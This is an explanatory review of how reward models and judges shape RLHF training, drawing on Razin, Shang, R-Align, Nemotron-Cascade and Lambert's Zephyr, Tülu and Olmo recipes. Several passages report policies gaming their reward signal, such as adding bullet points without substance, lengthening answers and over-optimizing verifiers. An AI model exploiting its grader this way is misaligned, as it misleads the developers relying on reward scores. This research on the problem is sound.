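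$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy generates independently for the prompt $x$. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, with the variance averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

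Suppose a policy is equally likely to write answers A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.00007. Another scores them 0.9, 0 and 0.1. It ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 67%, but its variance is 0.16. The theorem's minimum training time is about 13 times longer for the perfectly accurate reward model.

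Razin and colleagues accept that scale matters, and they put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling, such as multiplying the first model's scores by a hundred, doesn't fix a reward model that separates answers well in general but poorly among those a particular policy generates. The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no score that doesn't account for the policy can identify the best reward model for every policy.

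They also proved that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model will be arbitrarily slow compared with training with one that is almost always wrong. To see how such an inaccurate reward model can still work, suppose it ranks the best of 1,000 possible answers first but gets every other pair backwards. It ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but a policy that maximizes its score will end up giving the best answer.

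These are extreme cases, and the proofs simplify training by assuming exact updates and, for some results, a policy that stores a separate number for every possible answer. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, also divide scores by their spread within each group of answers, which should weaken the effect. Still, Razin and colleagues' experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some with GRPO, supported the theory. Low variance could be why Tülu improved so little when trained with the Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues' PPO results don't include the variances needed to check.

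Accuracy also treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which mistakes actually hurt. In their simplest setting, each possible answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability. During training the logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes therefore makes little difference. Nor does a wrong score that is still below average, because the answer won't become more popular.

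Some reward model mistakes help training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.284. The policy quickly shifts towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's logit grows.

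Shang and colleagues turned this into a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using ArmoRM, another reward model, as a stand-in for human judgment. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative, so it isn't yet a reliable way to choose a reward model. Developers also have to sample answers from their own policy to calculate it, so it can't produce one leaderboard for everybody.

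### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models offer something else to check, because they write out their reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On pairs made from RewardBench 2 without Ties, they scored 87.9% and 88.5%, and on two other benchmarks they were also within a point of each other. (Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, so these figures aren't comparable with the scores above.)

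Lai and colleagues then trained one Qwen3-8B policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average on eight evaluations went from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B, but performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

To find out why, they had Gemini 3 Pro compare the two judges' explanations with reference explanations. When RRM-32B picked the right answer on RewardBench 2, its reasoning failed this check 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, a judge might prefer a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. The benchmark gives full credit for that choice, but a policy trained with that judge can learn to add bullet points without being sympathetic.

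Lai and colleagues trained an 8B judge for accuracy alone, which raised its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained with that judge averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 for the policy trained with the untrained judge. When they also rewarded the judge for sound explanations, the policy reached 59.7.

Across the reward models tested, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at only 0.38 with the policy's performance, while the share of items with both the right verdict and a sound explanation correlated at 0.92. The higher correlation is probably inflated. It comes from a handful of reward models, most of them closely related, and one policy that collapsed could account for much of it. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them. The pair of runs with nearly identical scores is more convincing evidence that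 accuracy leaves out something important, because it doesn't depend on a correlation.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, offers more favorable evidence for benchmarks. It describes reward models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5. Their scores on the original RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. The largest also produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, when scoring corrected for style. The policy trained with the 7B reward model raised its reward partly by writing longer answers, and its training was prone to collapse.

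The 72B reward model then improved policies built on the newer Qwen3 on nearly every evaluation. This is further reason to doubt that a reward model must share the policy's exact lineage. Wang and colleagues still call RewardBench a useful but imperfect proxy. In their experience, low-scoring reward models usually led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily lead to the best policy. They suspect that small gains above 90 hardly matter, and that how easily a policy can game the reward model matters much more.

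## Evidence from practice: Lambert's models, newsletter and book

Lambert argued for better reward models while helping to build four assistants that did not learn from the scores of the usual kind, a separately trained classifier. He worked on Zephyr at Hugging Face, then on Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 at Ai2. Classifiers led the first RewardBench rankings, but the assistants' developers relied mostly on language models as judges and on verifiers, which are programs that check an answer.

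| Model | Signal for DPO | Signal for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (October 2023) | GPT-4's ratings | No such stage |
| Tülu 2 (November 2023) | The same GPT-4 ratings | No such stage |
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | GPT-4o's judgments | Verifiers |
| Olmo 3 Think (November 2025) | A strong model's answer over a weak model's, with no judge | Verifiers, plus Qwen3 32B as a judge for chat |
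| Olmo 3 Instruct (November 2025) | The same pairing, plus GPT-4.1's judgments | Verifiers, plus Qwen3 32B as a judge for chat |

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a small chat model without paying for human annotation. They used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They trained Mistral's 7B model first on example conversations, then on these pairs with DPO. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

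DPO minimizes the same loss as reward model training, but with the policy's implicit reward in place of a separate score:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,\beta(\Delta_{\text{rejected}} - \Delta_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much training has raised an answer's log-probability, and Zephyr used a $\beta$ of 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 2, the loss falls to 0.55. The loss depends only on the difference between these two increases, so the choice of rejected answer matters as much as the choice of chosen answer.

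Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of the 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. But GPT-4 grades MT-Bench, and Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's preferences. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with no judge, the much larger Llama model scored 69.8 and Zephyr scored 61.4. Zephyr also beat Xwin-LM 7B, which was trained with PPO, but the two started from different base models.

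*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) describes how Ivison, Wang and colleagues chose DPO for Tülu 2 because it was simple to implement. They copied Zephyr's settings and found that these worked for models of up to 70 billion parameters. At that size, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, another test judged by GPT-4, from 86.6% to 95.1%. The average over seven evaluations fell from 73.8 to 72.1, mostly because multilingual question answering dropped by almost 18 points.

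The two projects show that a team could get excellent chat scores without a reward model. A reward model might still have helped, but neither team tested this by training on the same data with a reward model and PPO. Ivison, Lambert and others made that comparison in 2024, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

### Tülu 3 and verifiable rewards

Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR. In *Tülu 3*, his newsletter post about the release, Lambert calls it a simple idea that replaces the reward model in RLHF with a scoring function. For a math problem, the function can compare the policy's final answer with the known answer. Lambert acknowledges that earlier methods such as VinePPO were closely related. He was excited that RLVR, applied after DPO, improved the average score instead of raising one evaluation at the expense of others.

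RLVR also narrows one of the gaps that Lambert and Calandra described in 2023. If developers want correct answers and reward correct answers, the policy has no learned approximation of that goal to exploit. When Ai2 scaled up the recipe, RLVR improved MATH benchmark results more for the 405B model than for the 70B and 8B versions, according to Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*. RLVR doesn't help with requests for advice or a poem, which have no known answer to compare against.

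### Olmo 3: verifiers, with a judge for chat

Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which lists Lambert among its core contributors, explains the choice of signals in unusual detail.

For Think's DPO stage, they assumed that a large model writes better answers than a much smaller one, so they used Qwen3 32B for every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B for every rejected one. The older method, in which a judge compares answers from a varied pool of models, was a poor fit because few open models have visible reasoning.

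The pairing worked surprisingly well. When the team trained an early Olmo model to imitate the 32B model's answers, the Olmo model's average on ten evaluations fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same answers as the chosen answers in DPO pairs, the average rose to 72.9. The early Olmo model had apparently learned all it could from copying Qwen but could still learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

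Instruct's data included pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The team first replaced Tülu 3's judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and also used stronger models to write the answers. The average score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the older preference data. It rose to 57.4 only after the team made sure that weak models contributed answers and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Because the team had changed both the judge and the models writing the answers, the result doesn't show how much a better judge helps on its own. It does suggest that a judge's accuracy is of limited use when all the answers are good. Combining the judged pairs with the pairs of big-model and small-model answers gave 60.4, better than either alone.

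For reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues used a verifier wherever they could:

- In math, a program compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 or 0.
- In coding, the reward depends on whether the program passes a set of tests.
- For instructions with precise constraints, the answer earns 1 only if it meets all of them.
- In chat, Qwen3 32B gives a score between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against.

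Chat prompts made up about 20% of the reinforcement learning data for Think and 29% for Instruct, so the generative judge had a small but important role. When the team trained a model only on precise instructions, its scores for following them rose but its AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on the full mixture avoided this trade-off, which the team credits to the judge's reward for well-formed chat. The mixture also produced lower training rewards in each domain than specialized runs did, but evaluation results were no worse, which suggests that a verifier, like a reward model, can be over-optimized.

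The reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied matters for this judge too. Olmo 3's algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \bar{r}$$

Suppose a verifier scores four answers 1, 1, 0 and 0, so each score is 0.5 away from the average. If the chat judge scores them 0.72, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70, the largest difference from the average is only 0.01, so the push towards better chat is 50 times weaker. Many versions of GRPO correct for this by dividing by the spread of the scores, but Ettinger and colleagues removed that step because it gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

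Including a judge didn't always protect chat quality. During reinforcement learning, the 32B Instruct model rose from 23.3% to 57.9% on the AIME 2025 math competition, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8.

### What a model report can establish

Papers like these are good evidence of what a team chose and whether the finished model worked, but much weaker evidence about the alternatives. In his Tülu 3 post, Lambert expected preference datasets to grow to about as many prompts as the datasets of example conversations. He also reported gains from preference pairs that included the model's own answers. A year later, Olmo 3 Instruct used 260,000 prompts for DPO and 2.15 million for example conversations, and Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs contained no answers by Olmo. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes both produced strong models.

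Ettinger and colleagues tested some alternatives and found, for example, that AlpacaEval scores stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs. They also tested whether doing DPO before reinforcement learning helped. On the 7B Think model, reinforcement learning alone raised the average from 70.1 to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1, though each figure comes from a single evaluation run. But reinforcement learning was too expensive for them to try every dataset and algorithm, and they reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model to save time and compute.

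None of these comparisons replaces the chat judge with a trained classifier. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade team trained policies with classifiers and got good results, so Ai2's choices are not evidence that classifiers have become useless.

### The newsletter

Lambert announced RewardBench in March 2024 in Interconnects' *Evaluations*, where he argued that testing models was no longer only about performance. Readers also had to trust whoever ran the test, and someone had to pay for it. One run of AlpacaEval cost between $5 and $15, which adds up for an academic lab that tests many versions of a model. Companies could afford the tests but had a reason to favor their own products. Lambert thought Ai2 was well placed because it was a non-profit that also built models. That's a fair argument, but Ai2 isn't neutral either, since its own models appear on the RewardBench leaderboard.

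In the same post he called reward models "the fulcrum point of good RLHF". He believed that leading companies depended on good reward models, while open developers used DPO and tuned their models to the few chat benchmarks they could afford. This view helps explain why his models did not match his advocacy.

He was also wary of language models as judges and wanted to limit how far people trusted them until researchers understood what the models were doing. His concern was about ranking finished models. Using a judge for training, as Olmo 3 did, is riskier because the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes. In Ettinger and colleagues' DPO data, GPT-4.1 tended to prefer longer answers, so for chat they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

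A blog post from the following year, *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025), disputes the value of chasing higher RewardBench scores. It estimates that around 95% of the labels are correct and concludes that further optimization is probably counterproductive. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a reward model can get about 150 of the 2,985 items "right" only by agreeing with a mistake. The 95% is a personal estimate, but the best models had already reached that level, so the warning seems sensible. The post also credits RewardBench with a strong legacy, because later benchmarks reused its code and data. Lambert probably wouldn't object to much of this. Ai2 released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, the month of the post.

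### The RLHF book

Lambert started the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in May 2024 and had a first complete draft by April 2025. According to the book's website, he gave it a final polish for print in April 2026 and last updated the online text on 25 July 2026. He offers the online version for free, along with code and a lecture course, and Manning publishes the print edition.

In the book, Lambert treats reward models as a basic part of RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as when a game keeps score. Lambert explains in the reward modeling chapter that a reward model fills this role as a "proxy objective", a stand-in for the preferences that developers can't write down. The print version of the chapter, Manning's *Reward Modeling*, covers the Bradley-Terry method and the standard architecture before other varieties.

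The UCLA ECE RLHF Reading Group's notes on the chapter, from its *Week 3 — Feb 26* session, distinguish these easily confused varieties by what they learn from and what they output. Besides the Bradley-Terry model and the value function (the extra model that PPO uses), the notes describe outcome reward models, which learn from answers marked right or wrong, and process reward models, which score each step, so developers need a rule for combining the scores. The notes also cover how researchers benchmark reward models and the models' problems, including a bias towards style and poor performance on text unlike the training data.

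The book treats evaluating models as a less settled subject than building reward models. The website lists evaluation with synthetic data, tool use and character training (shaping a model's personality) as "understudied or emerging research questions". The course outline in Lambert's *Lecture 2* puts reward models in the core training pipeline and evaluation under practical considerations, next to over-optimization.

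### Lambert's position in late 2026

In his November 2026 Cornell talk, Lambert, then executive director of Trillium Labs, divided the recent history of post-training into periods. Until 2023, most recipes followed InstructGPT's three steps. Developers added more stages and RLVR in 2024, and large-scale reinforcement learning became central in 2025. In 2026, teams began training many specialist models and merging their skills into a single model.

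Lambert showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. He listed language-model graders among the reasons that reinforcement learning uses so much compute. Generative reward models have therefore remained important even as verifiers replaced reward models for math and code.

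The tasks have changed too. Lambert cited figures from one day of training at Microsoft AI, when the median attempt at a web research problem took 51 minutes and 89 turns. Both versions of RewardBench test a much smaller task, choosing between finished answers to a prompt, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a grader can follow an hour-long attempt.

In a post of 30 November, Lambert named six research questions that he considers badly underexplored: the design of the software around a model, character training, open environments for reinforcement learning, efficient reasoning, scaling laws for reinforcement learning, and systems of many models. Reward model benchmarks are not on this list of neglected subjects, but researchers have published many of them since 2024, so their absence does not imply that he has abandoned them. Character training may well need new benchmarks, because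 no verifier can check whether a model has the personality its developers intended.
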